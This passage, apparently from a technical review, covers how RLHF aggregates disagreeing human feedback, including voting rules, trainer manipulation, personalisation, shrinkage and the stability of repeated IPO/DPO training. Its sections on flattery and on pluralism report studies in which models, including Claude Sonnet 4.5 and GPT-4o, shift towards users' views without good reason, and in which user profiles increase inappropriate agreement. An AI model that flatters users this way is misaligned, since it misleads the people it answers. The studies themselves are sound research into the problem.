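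Nash learning has the best known guarantee when the developer has only anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues for trainers whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each reward gap multiplied by a number η. For large η, no rule can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best possible average reward. Nash learning reaches this limit, while pooled training guarantees at most about 1/η. If η is 20, Nash learning guarantees roughly 10% and pooled training at most roughly 5%. These are worst-case guarantees, and Nash learning can do worse than the Borda winner in a particular case, as the table shows.

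The policy can also pick a trainer at random and give that trainer's favourite response, so that each response appears in proportion to the number of trainers who like it best. In the example, each group sometimes gets its favourite, but the average is lower than with B, which nobody in the larger group minds much. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a related approach in which each group's influence is proportional to its size. A setting controls how strongly the policy favours the winner, and the paper proves that no finite value always preserves the majority's order of preference. A developer therefore has to give up some proportionality to follow the majority more closely.

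**Medians.** To find a response's median reward, the developer sorts all the trainers' rewards for it and takes the middle one. Since 60% of trainers give A 10 points, its median is 10 whatever the others give it, so the rule does little to protect a minority. Its main advantage is that exaggerated rewards have little effect on the result.

### Why trainers may exaggerate

Suppose three trainers want answers of 100, 120 and 200 words. The mean is 140 and the median is 120. If the third trainer claims to want 380 words, the mean rises to 200, the length they actually want. The median stays at 120 however large a number they give. They could change the median only by claiming to want fewer than 120 words, which would move it further from 200.

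The median's resistance to extreme values is a drawback when the person with the extreme preference has the strongest need. If the third trainer needs 200 words and the others would barely notice the difference, the median is still 120.

People can manipulate pooled comparisons in a similar way. In the 60–40 example, the larger group prefers A but gets B. If just over a third of its members claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below 0.6 and A takes first place. Under the rule for the worst-off group, people gain by appearing worse off than they are. If the larger group claims that B is worth only 2 points to it, the policy's share of A rises from 29% to 44%. The group's real reward rises from 7.1 to 7.8, and the other group's falls to 5.6.

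A training method is strategy-proof if no trainer can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises average reward is strategy-proof. In the worst case, a single trainer can make the average-reward method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including that trainer, cares about.

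Fully preventing trainers from gaining by misreporting their preferences can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* trainers, a strategy-proof method can guarantee no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, or 1% with 100 trainers. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting with three or more options, which shows that a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and both fixed options may be bad.

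Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method in which trainers can gain only a little by lying. It works in four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each trainer's comparisons, giving a weight to each feature of a response.
2. Work out the range of weights that is consistent with each trainer's data.
3. Take the median across trainers, separately for each feature, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
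4. Choose the policy with the best result under the least favourable of these medians.

With *d* features and *n* comparisons per trainer, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

possible gain from lying: √(d/n)

loss of average reward: √(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Collecting four times as many comparisons from each trainer halves the possible gain from lying. Adding trainers shrinks the first part of the loss but increases the second. If the number of trainers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

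These guarantees require that the policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is doubtful for features like brevity and detail. Each trainer's comparisons also have to cover the full range of possible behaviour. The first part of the loss relies on the median approaching the mean as more trainers join, which doesn't happen if a fixed 60% want one thing and 40% another.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study two simpler strategy-proof options. The developer can hold a vote on each choice the model will face, counting only which response each person prefers, so nobody gains by overstating how much they care. Alternatively, the model can follow a randomly drawn trainer, who has no reason to lie because only their own favourite counts. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, a single model can give everyone the same expected reward as this random draw. Both options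 ignore how strongly people feel, so they can't help a minority that cares a great deal.

Developers can also use payments to encourage truthful answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that do this even when nobody can check the answers, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, modelling groups separately, and collecting richer feedback than simple choices.

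How much protection against manipulation a developer needs depends on who the trainers are. An annotator paid to judge a few hundred unrelated pairs has little reason to manipulate the result and little idea how. Users who want a public chatbot to favour their political side have more reason to, and they can coordinate.

### What no rule can do

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two famous impossibility theorems to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow's concerns rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. No such rule can always meet three conditions:

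- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always decides.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%, but adding C puts B ahead. Amartya Sen's theorem is about individual rights, which let a person's own preference settle certain choices regardless of what others want. A rule that handles every possible set of preferences and respects unanimous ones can guarantee such rights to at most one person.

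These theorems show that no method works perfectly in every case, but a developer may face only cases where one does. For example, if everyone has an ideal answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it, the median ideal length beats any other in a majority vote. Arrow's theorem also assumes that the developer has only rankings, so a developer can avoid its result by using information about how strongly people hold their preferences.

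*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect how social choice theorems apply to it. Voters in an election choose from a short, fixed list, while a reward model has to score prompts and responses that no trainer has seen, on behalf of users who never gave feedback. The reward model can therefore fail by generalizing badly to these new cases, which isn't a problem for ordinary voting rules.

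A reward model that scored each response independently would always respect a unanimous preference, but real reward models compute every score from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one response above another even though every trainer prefers the second. Training optimizes the overall fit, so it may get a unanimous preference wrong to fit other comparisons that are more numerous or involve larger differences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also shows that such models can contradict majority preferences that are consistent with one another, even when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

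Researchers are still working on remedies. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for training these simple reward models. The algorithm violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than Bradley–Terry training, and it also works on real data with missing comparisons and cycles. The next step is to extend it to more complex reward models, including those that developers use for chatbots.

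### Whether to aggregate at all

Some researchers think a model should often avoid settling on one answer. Wu and Bodhwani describe three alternatives, using the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. The model could present the main views people hold, which researchers call Overton pluralism. It could answer from whichever perspective the user specifies, such as that of people with limited mobility. Or it could give each answer as often as people do, so if 50% of residents favour more car-free streets, it would answer yes 50% of the time.

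The review found 29 studies that pursued at least one of these goals and measured success against the views of real people. Some studies counted more than once, giving 38 entries. Of these, 18 were about matching the population's shares, 16 were about following a specified perspective, and only four were about presenting the range of views, which is the most obvious option when a single user asks a single question.

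Halpern and colleagues describe a way to preserve disagreement among trainers. The developer trains a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the splits among trainers, so if trainers split 60–40 between two answers, the models' votes do too. The system can then show several answers, write a statement that reflects the common ground, or pick one of the models at random for each response.

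A chatbot's answers can match the population's split of opinion even if no user ever meets an opposing view. This happens when half of all users support a policy, half oppose it, and the chatbot agrees with whoever it is talking to. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that the model should acknowledge that its view is one of several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for good reasons, such as new evidence, not because the user insists.

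Vishwarupe and colleagues tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on questions about contested values. Both often shifted towards the user's view and seldom gave a principled reason. The test was small, with 198 cases for one model and 100 for the other. The researchers acknowledge that people may also dispute which changes of position count as principled.

Presenting the disagreement to the user suits questions of opinion, where the user can weigh the views and decide. It's less useful when the model has to act, such as by approving or refusing a request, or when trainers disagree about answer length, since describing their views would only make the answer longer. A random mixture suits creative work, which benefits from variety, but it's hard to defend for safety rules, because a user who gets a refusal could ask again and get a different answer. For those decisions, the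 developer still needs a single rule and has to choose whom it protects.

Training a model to state disagreement also requires feedback that rewards stating it. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that people often prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't. If the developer trains on those preferences, aggregating them will produce a model that agrees with everyone.

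## Deciding what changes the shared model and what applies to one person

When people disagree about something like answer length, the developer doesn't need to set one rule for everyone, because a chatbot can answer each user differently. So for each piece of feedback, the developer can change the shared model, change only the answers that person or group gets, or change nothing.

Suppose a user rejects an answer about programming. If they correctly point out that the recommended function no longer exists, the answer is wrong for everyone and the shared model should change. If they say the answer is too long, that complaint may apply only to them. If they give no reason and have never rejected an answer before, the developer can store the rating and wait for more evidence.

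### Cobot, an early trial with 254 trainers

An early trial of separate learning for each user took place in 2000 in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that took part like any other user. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public chat room that usually held five to twenty people.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. In a roll call, a word game popular in LambdaMOO, someone announces an opinion and everyone who shares it joins in. Any user could reward or punish Cobot, and the feedback applied to its latest action. Hugs and spankings also counted as feedback, but with less weight. In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171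 reward and punishment events from 254 users.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each user from that user's feedback alone. Cobot then acted on a mixture of the policies for the users in the room. The mixture was necessary because everyone present saw the same action, unlike in a private chat.

Cobot's researchers decided against one pooled policy partly because users differed so much that who was present mattered more than anything else about the situation. A pooled policy would have had to learn this from the data. With fewer than 700 feedback events a month, it would have learned too slowly, and users would have lost interest if their training had no visible effect. The researchers also expected a few people to give far more feedback than the rest, and they didn't want those people to control Cobot's behaviour for everyone.

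Of Cobot's 254 users, 218 gave at most 20 feedback events and only 15 gave 50 or more. One person, "User M", gave 594, almost a fifth of the total. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M chose them 99% of the time. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M came in and became more even again when User M left. User M's feedback did not alter the policies for other users. If Cobot gave equal weight to User M and four people with no clear preferences, roll calls would make up 38% of its actions, compared with 22% for those four alone.

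Using a separate policy for each user also meant that Cobot kept choosing almost at random for most of them, because they gave little feedback and their policies could not learn from anyone else's.

Although Cobot learned what its most active trainers wanted, its average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. Users valued novelty, so an action that first amused them could later annoy them. Satisfied users also stopped giving feedback. For example, if a user rewards half of all good actions at first and a tenth of them later, the average reward falls from 0.10 to 0.08 per action even if the share of good actions rises from 20% to 80%.

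User M and another active trainer gave less feedback of either kind as Cobot's behaviour came to match their preferences. That fits the second explanation, though they may also have become bored. The researchers therefore compared the rewards User M gave for each action with the policy Cobot learned and the actions it took. The order of the actions was almost identical in all three.

### Sharing most of a reward model

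Newer methods let a person with little feedback benefit from everyone else's. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) divides the reward model into a large shared part and a short list of numbers, or vector, for each person. The shared part scores every response on several features, and the person's vector says how much each feature matters to them:

score for a person = sum over features of (person's weight × response's score on the feature)

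Suppose a formal answer scores 2 for formality and 1 for detail, while a casual one scores 0 and 2. The table shows the formula's results for two people and for their average.

| | Weight on formality | Weight on detail | Formal answer's score | Casual answer's score | Chance of preferring the formal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
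| Average weights | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

If two people prefer opposite answers, a model trained on their pooled feedback scores the answers equally and reflects neither preference. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a similar case to explain why a single reward can fail everyone.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also describes each person by weights over a few shared reward functions. To add a new user, *LoRe* (2025) keeps the shared functions fixed and learns only the user's weights from a few examples. *FaST* (2025) builds its reward model from frozen models that each score one feature, so it learns only the personal weights. In all these designs, the developer can adjust one person's weights without affecting anyone else. Retraining the shared functions or features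 affects everybody, so the developer should do it less often and with more evidence.

How much people have in common depends on the task. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could predict which facts about a user would be useful later. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.76 when it learned from the same user's other facts and 0.62 when it learned only from 19 other people. On a second dataset, the scores were 0.72 and 0.67. Learning only from other people therefore kept about half of the improvement over chance on the first dataset and about three quarters on the second.

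### Learning what a community prefers

When individuals give too little feedback, a developer can learn from groups instead. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used comments from 187 Reddit communities. They treated a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it received at least twice as many upvotes, which gave them more than a million comparisons. They then put the community's name before each question and trained Llama 2 7B with DPO, so that the same question could have different best answers in different communities.

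GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the community concerned.

| Topic | Wins against DPO without community names | Wins with a random community's name against the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 57% | 48% |
| Science | 56% | 44% |
| History | 62% | 44% |
| Politics | 60% | 41% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55% | 46% |

The names helped most where communities had different values or rules. For example, one history forum expects detailed answers with sources, and another doesn't. People preferred the community-specific answers 46.5% of the time and the ordinary ones 37.1%, and most of the rest were ties. However, many of the judges weren't regular members of the communities. Upvotes also hide disagreement within a community, so the method can overlook minorities there, just as pooled training does in a whole population.

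### Written profiles and steering

Personal settings can be kept outside a reward model, as written descriptions of what each user likes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to learn these descriptions. When a user substantially edits a draft, a language model describes the preference that best explains the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". For the next draft, the system looks up the descriptions from the most similar past documents, combines them and adds the result to the prompt. This lets preferences vary by task, so a user can have an informal style for friends and a formal one for colleagues.

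In tests of 200 documents each, with GPT-4 simulating the user, the method's output needed less editing than output from the alternatives. Users can also read and correct the description. Gao and colleagues chose this method over retraining a model for each user because retraining is expensive and can invalidate the safety tests the original model passed.

Some preferences are hard to put into words. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) applies them by changing a model's internal activity, without retraining it. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. UPSHIFT records these numbers for the first reply in a conversation and for a later reply that takes the user's corrections into account. It subtracts the first list from the second and averages the differences over many conversations. Changes specific to one topic should mostly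 cancel out, leaving a direction that reflects what the user keeps asking for. UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of this direction to the model's activity whenever the model answers that user.

The researchers tested UPSHIFT with 40 simulated users based on LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations, and then an AI judge playing that user compared answers on ten new topics. With the best settings, Elo ratings rose from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 for Qwen3-32B. Gaps of this size correspond to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

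Much of this gain may not have come from personalization. In a smaller test, a user's own direction beat other users' directions by only 32 to 105 points, which corresponds to winning 55% to 65% of the time. One possible reason is that most of the simulated users wanted similar changes. If real users do too, those changes belong in the shared model.

UPSHIFT also ties personal settings to one version of the model. After the developer updates the shared model, the old directions may no longer work, and the system may have to recalculate them.

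### How far to move from the group to the person

Whichever method a developer uses, a new user's settings should start at the group's average and move towards the user's own choices as evidence accumulates. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The weight on the user's own data is

weight = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of comparisons the user has made, and k is the variance of the noise within one person's choices divided by the variance between people. The group's average gets the rest of the weight. With k = 10, the weight is 0.33 after 5 comparisons, 0.5 after 10 and 0.8 after 40.

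Suppose people choose brief answers 60% of the time on average, and a new user chooses the brief answer in all of their first five comparisons. With k = 10, the estimate for this user is 0.33 × 100% + 0.67 × 60%, or 73%. Adding ten imaginary comparisons to the user's five, with the brief answer chosen in six of the ten, would give the same result. If the user has chosen the brief answer in 36 of 40 comparisons, the estimate is 84%.

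Repeat tests provide a way to estimate k for choices between two options:

k = chance of contradicting oneself / (chance that two people disagree − chance of contradicting oneself)

If people contradict themselves 25% of the time and two people disagree 40% of the time, k is 0.25 / 0.15, or about 1.7, and five comparisons get a weight of 0.75. If the rates are 43.6% and 48%, k is about 10. A large k means that people are inconsistent or similar to each other, and in both cases the system should stay close to the group for longer. k can also differ between features, for example if people vary more in how much detail they want than in how much they value accuracy.

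Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested shrinkage on 1,394 people in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot replies scored from 0 to 100. Raj adjusted the reward model's predictions for how high each person usually scores and how strongly their scores respond to differences in quality. The figures for people's usual scores imply a k of about 4.8, so a person's own data would get about half the weight after five ratings.

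| Adjustment | Typical error in predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 25.5 points |
| Separate for each person | 23.7 points |
| Separate, with shrinkage | 23.3 points |

Shrinkage beat the common adjustment once people had given at least five ratings, while separate adjustments without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to do so. At around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than treating everyone alike, so Raj recommends waiting until a person has given five. Shrinkage also made predictions worse for 28% of people. It makes someone with unusual tastes and few ratings look more average than they are, which is a particular problem if minorities give fewer ratings.

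Moving towards the average of similar people would reduce this problem, but demographic groups may be a poor way to decide who is similar. In PRISM, only one of six characteristics, gender, was clearly linked to people's scoring habits, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

These adjustments did not change which of two replies the model expected a person to prefer, because raising or stretching all of a person's scores leaves their order the same. The model was right 68% of the time with or without shrinkage. To give people different answers, the developer has to apply shrinkage to something that can change the order, such as the weights on features.

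### Promoting a personal lesson to everyone

Some personal feedback contains a lesson that would help other users. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, a system that manages such lessons for AI agents that work for several people. After each task, a language model writes down what the agent learned and assigns each lesson to one of four audiences: one user with one agent, one user with all agents, one agent with all users, or everyone. The choice depends on whom the lesson is valid for and who can see it without learning something private about the user. For example, a lesson about a bug in a software library can go to everyone, while a preferred date format stays with one user.

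The researchers tested this with five simulated users and seven agents.

| Memory | Tasks passed in the last round | Earlier preferences still followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 11% |
| Private to each user and agent | 78% | 80% |
| One memory for everyone | 86% | 11% |
| Four audiences, with regular review | 90% | 89% |

To protect privacy, MIXUA separates private details from the rest of each task record, and the process that reads those details can't write to shared memory. Private facts reached the wrong audience in at most 0.02% of checks, and a user's preferences appeared in another user's memory in 3.6%.

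Sharing a user's preferences with other users can do harm even when the preferences aren't secret. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares ways of doing a task between users but takes preferences only from the current user. In a coding test where users had their own rules, the model Gemma 4 scored 57.6 out of 100 with this system. It scored 50.1 when it was also given other users' preferences, marked as belonging to someone else. But another model, Qwen 3.6, still did slightly better with everything shared than with nothing shared.

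Both systems store lessons as notes, which a developer can delete one by one. Training a lesson into the shared model is harder to undo, so it needs stricter tests.

The developer should first ask whether the feedback corrects a fact or expresses a preference. The developer should check a factual correction against a reliable source, and one expert with good evidence can outweigh a thousand votes. To change the shared model, the fact must also matter to other people. A user's new address, for example, belongs in that user's private memory.

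A preference should become the default for everyone only if groups that usually disagree both support it. Suppose 70% of users want a change. If one group makes up three quarters of users and 90% of it wants the change, compared with 10% of the rest, the change should apply only to that group. If support is 70% in both groups, the change is a good candidate for the shared model. Each group also needs enough people to estimate its support reliably. With 20 people and 70% support, the margin of error is about 20 points, so an even split is still plausible. With 100 people, it is about 9 points.

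The developer also has to consider the harm if the lesson turns out to be wrong. Promoting it is worthwhile on average only if

probability that it is right > harm if wrong / (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

If a wrong lesson would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the developer needs to be at least 50% sure the lesson is right before changing the shared model. If a wrong lesson would do nine times as much harm, the developer needs to be at least 90% sure. Waiting can also do harm, so when someone reports a dangerous error in medical advice, the developer may need to withdraw the advice while experts check the correction.

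| Feedback | What should change |
|---|---|
| "That function was removed in the last version" | The shared model, once someone has checked |
| "Shorter, please" | This person's settings |
| "Cite your sources", from many members of a history forum | That community's settings |
| "My daughter has a nut allergy" | This person's private memory |
| "Stop telling me vaccines work" | Perhaps the tone, but not the facts |
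| One thumbs-down with no reason | Nothing yet |

### Personalisation as a source of stability

A shared model's training target can change even when nobody changes their mind, because the mix of users changes. Suppose 60% of weekday users want brief answers but only 45% of weekend users do. A model that follows the latest majority would change its style twice a week. If each person has their own setting for length, a change in who is online doesn't affect anyone's answers. A hostile user can also do less harm, because their bad feedback about style affects only their own answers.

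*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about a market where AI companies with their own aims compete for users. The proof assumes, roughly, that what each user wants matches some combination of the companies' aims. If companies can treat users differently, competition gives each user a result almost as good as a model built for them alone, using information that all the companies have. Existing users keep this guarantee when a newcomer with unusual preferences arrives.

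If each company must offer everyone the same model, existing users can lose a guarantee when a new user joins. A company might withhold information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. The proof concerns companies' incentives in an idealised market, so it doesn't show that training on personal feedback is stable.

Personal settings can also become unstable in ways that are harder to see. If half of all users drift towards very short answers and half towards very long ones, the average length stays the same. One person's settings can collapse just as a shared policy can, because a user who sees only brief answers can't choose a long one. The developer therefore has to track the spread between users as well as the average, and occasionally offer people answers that differ from the ones they usually choose.

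### Flattery, isolation and privacy

A system that knows what a person believes can please them by agreeing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested this by placing a user's profile directly before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. A long conversation between the profile and the question weakened the effect. Conversations that revealed the user's character without a profile raised agreement by about 2 points.

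*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with users, though not in every model. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was bad at building profiles. The paper suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user. Mirroring can go beyond opinions, and *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether models accept users' false statements and confirm memories that aren't in their records.

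A developer can reduce the problem by leaving the profile out when a question calls for a factual correction, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* recommends. Similarly, if a reward model with personal weights has agreement as one of its features, the developer should not let personal feedback raise that feature's weight, because people who reward agreement would get more of it.

Isolation is harder to measure, because each answer may be reasonable on its own. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, warns that people could lose the common information they need for public debate, and that a system that satisfies their current values too well may stop them from reconsidering those values. But a single shared model can narrow opinion too. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models increased the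 number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. She proposes personalising within limits and still showing people a range of views.

A system may also be able to infer someone's politics, health or finances from their personal settings for style and topics. Developers should therefore collect only the data they need and let people see, correct and delete it. Deletion is easier while the data stays in a separate profile or vector than after the shared model has learned from it. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes an early control of this kind, which let users opt out of Cobot's statistics about who interacted with whom and still talk to it.

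### Limits that no user can move

Gârbacea separates behaviour that mainly affects the user from behaviour that affects others. She would let users choose the tone, length, format and level of difficulty, but would require factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to other people to stay the same for everyone. For sensitive subjects and questions of value, which fall between these two groups, she would allow personalisation only if users can see and control it and the system avoids reinforcing harmful patterns.

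Putting these limits into the reward model as a penalty may not be enough. Suppose a harmful answer scores 9 for a particular user, a safe one scores 3, and the penalty for harm is 5. The harmful answer still scores higher, by 4 to 3. It is safer to remove every answer that fails the shared rules and then choose the remaining one with the highest personal score. This still depends on how well the system recognises harmful answers, but a high personal score can't override the rules.

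Some preferences about style can also affect the facts in an answer. A user may want a simpler explanation of a medicine, and the easiest way to simplify it is to leave out a rare but serious side effect. A warmer tone can make a correction sound like agreement. Developers can check for such changes by asking the same question under many different profiles and comparing the claims and warnings in the answers, ignoring differences in wording.

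## Setting the update rule so that repeated training settles

Feedback on the shared model arrives after every release, so the developer must decide how far each new batch should move the policy. If the steps are too large or each round builds too heavily on the last, the policy may swing back and forth or collapse even though no trainer has changed their mind.

### Two trainers who take turns

Suppose one number describes the length of a model's answers, with 0 for medium. One trainer wants +1 and another wants −1. They take turns, and each moves the model a fraction η of the way to their own target:

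new setting = old setting + η × (trainer's target − old setting)

With η = 0.5 and a start at 0, the first trainer moves the model to 0.5, the second to −0.25, and the first back to 0.375. The model keeps swinging either side of zero, and its distance from zero approaches η/(2 − η), which is 0.33 for η = 0.5 and 0.05 for η = 0.1.

The same thing happens in many optimisation problems. Bertsekas explains in *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (2015) that a method that corrects one source of error at a time with a constant step size typically keeps oscillating around the solution. The size of the swings is roughly proportional to the step size.

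| Change to the training | Swing either side of zero | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0.5) | 0.33 | – |
| Smaller steps (η = 0.1) | 0.05 | A change that both trainers want takes 22 updates instead of 4 to get 90% of the way |
| One update from both trainers together | 0 | The developer has to wait for both |
| Releasing the average of the last two checkpoints | 0 | The model in training still swings |

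Batching works because the two pulls cancel before the model moves. Real trainers arrive in no fixed order, though, so the same side sometimes gives feedback several times in a row. If each update comes from one of the two trainers at random, the model's typical distance from zero is √(η/(2 − η)), or 0.58 for η = 0.5 and 0.23 for η = 0.1. Basing each update on 100 such random choices reduces these distances to a tenth.

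The developer can also shrink the steps over time. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the setting is always the average of all the feedback so far. After 99 updates it is within about 0.01 of zero, but the next trainer can move it only 1% of the way to their target. Bertsekas notes that people usually keep the step constant, or reduce it to a small positive value at which the remaining swings don't matter. The developer could also start with single corrections, which make fast progress when the model is far from the solution, and use larger batches later.

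Averaging checkpoints takes little compute, but it is less exact for a language model than for a single number, because averaging two models' parameters doesn't exactly average their behaviour.

These measures don't fully stop the policy from swinging when trainers' preferences form a cycle. It can still swing even if every trainer contributes to every batch, because which response wins depends on what the policy currently produces.

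### Three settings for repeated training

Chen and colleagues analyse this problem with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. IPO raises the probability of a response according to its win rate, which is the average chance that trainers prefer it to the responses they compare it with. One round of training gives

new probability ∝ (current probability)^α × (base probability)^(1 − α) × e^(β × win rate)

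where ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. The developer controls three settings:

- β is the strength of the update. It equals 1/τ, so a large β means a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. It has nothing to do with the β that described trainers' accuracy earlier.
- λ is the share of on-policy data, meaning feedback on responses from the model now in training. The other responses come from a fixed source, such as an older model.
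- α is how far the reference model follows the current policy. At 0 it stays at the original base model, and at 1 each round's reference is the latest policy.

Developers have good reasons to set λ and α high. On-policy data shows what trainers think of the responses that users will see, and the company that makes the coding tool Cursor relies on it. Refreshing the reference model lets improvements build up from round to round.

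### When a cycle makes the policy swing

In the earlier cycle with three equal groups, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two thirds to one third. If the policy gives each response a third of the time, every response has a win rate of one half and training leaves the policy unchanged. The table shows what happens if the policy starts slightly away from these equal shares, with α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 12.

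| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 38% |
| 2 | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| 3 | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| 5 | 51% | 31% | 18% |

The lead passes from A to C to B and back to A, whose share is then larger than at the start. With β = 3 and the same starting shares, each response's share is within half a percentage point of one third after five rounds.

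Whether the swings grow depends on two effects. Imagine the policy as a point on a map, with the balanced policy in the middle. Each round, the reference model keeps a fraction α of the point's distance from the middle. The trainers' preferences push the point sideways, because when A is too common they favour C rather than an even mix. The sideways push is aβλ/√3 times the current distance, where *a* is the majority's margin over one half. The two movements are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance grows if

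α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

Here *a* is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the balanced policy is unstable when β exceeds 9. At β = 12 the distance grows by about 26% a round at first.

Chen and colleagues also proved when the policy must settle, whatever the trainers' preferences:

α + βλS/2 < 1

S measures how far the win rates are from 50–50. Formally, it is the largest singular value of the win-rate table after subtracting one half from every entry. When the condition holds, each round of training brings any two policies closer together, so repeated training leads to the same policy from every starting point. In the three-group cycle, S is √3 × a, or about 0.29, and the condition holds for β below about 3.46.

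| β when λ = 1 | β when λ = 0.5 | Behaviour with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.46 | Below 6.93 | The policy settles from any start |
| 3.46 to 9 | 6.93 to 18 | Small disturbances die out, but the theorem doesn't cover policies that start far away |
| Above 9 | Above 18 | The policy moves away from the balance and keeps swinging |

Halving λ, the share of on-policy data, doubles both limits on β because β and λ appear only as a product. Letting the reference follow the policy more closely lowers both limits. With λ = 1, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the limit for guaranteed settling from 3.46 to 0.69 and the limit for instability from 9 to 4.5.

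At α = 1 the balanced policy is unstable for every β, because nothing pulls the policy back to it. But the policy can move away slowly. When λ and β are also 1, its distance from balance grows by less than half a percent a round and takes about 150 rounds to double, so a developer who plans ten rounds would not notice.

DPO is more sensitive than IPO. In the same cycle with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, it becomes unstable at a β of 2.25, a quarter of the limit for IPO. DPO converts win rates into Bradley–Terry scores, and near an even split, a small change in win rate changes the score by four times that amount.

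### Why agreement brings collapse

A policy can collapse even when the preferences contain no cycle, as in the earlier example of a 60% preference for brief answers over long ones. Whatever mix of answers the policy produces, the win rate for brief answers is 0.1 higher, so every round pushes the policy toward brief answers and the pushes add up. When the preferences form a cycle, the direction of the push keeps changing, so the policy circles.

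How much they add up depends on α. Each round keeps a fraction α of the previous push, α² of the one before that, and so on, and these fractions sum to 1/(1 − α). The policy therefore settles at

final log-odds = base model's log-odds + β × gap in win rates / (1 − α)

The table uses β = 4 and compares a balanced base model with one that gives long answers 80% of the time.

| α | Brief answers, balanced base model | Brief answers, base model with 80% long |
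|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 93% |
| 1 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |

The base model only adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. That amount matters a great deal when α is small, but hardly matters when α is close to 1, because the accumulated pushes are so large. A strong pull back towards the base model prevents collapse, but starting from a more diverse model doesn't when α is close to 1.

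Chen and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of responses, provided that trainers' preferences are strongly transitive. This means that the responses have a clear order and each does at least as well against every opponent as those ranked below it. If α = 1, the policy's probability concentrates entirely on the top response. If α is below 1 and the base model is balanced, the top response's eventual share is at least

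1 − 1 / (e^(βλδ / (2(1 − α))) − 1)

where δ is the smallest gap in win rates between neighbouring responses, counting only the comparisons with responses from the fixed source. The bound is loose. In the example above, with α = 0.9 and half the data on-policy, it guarantees nothing, although the real share is 98%.

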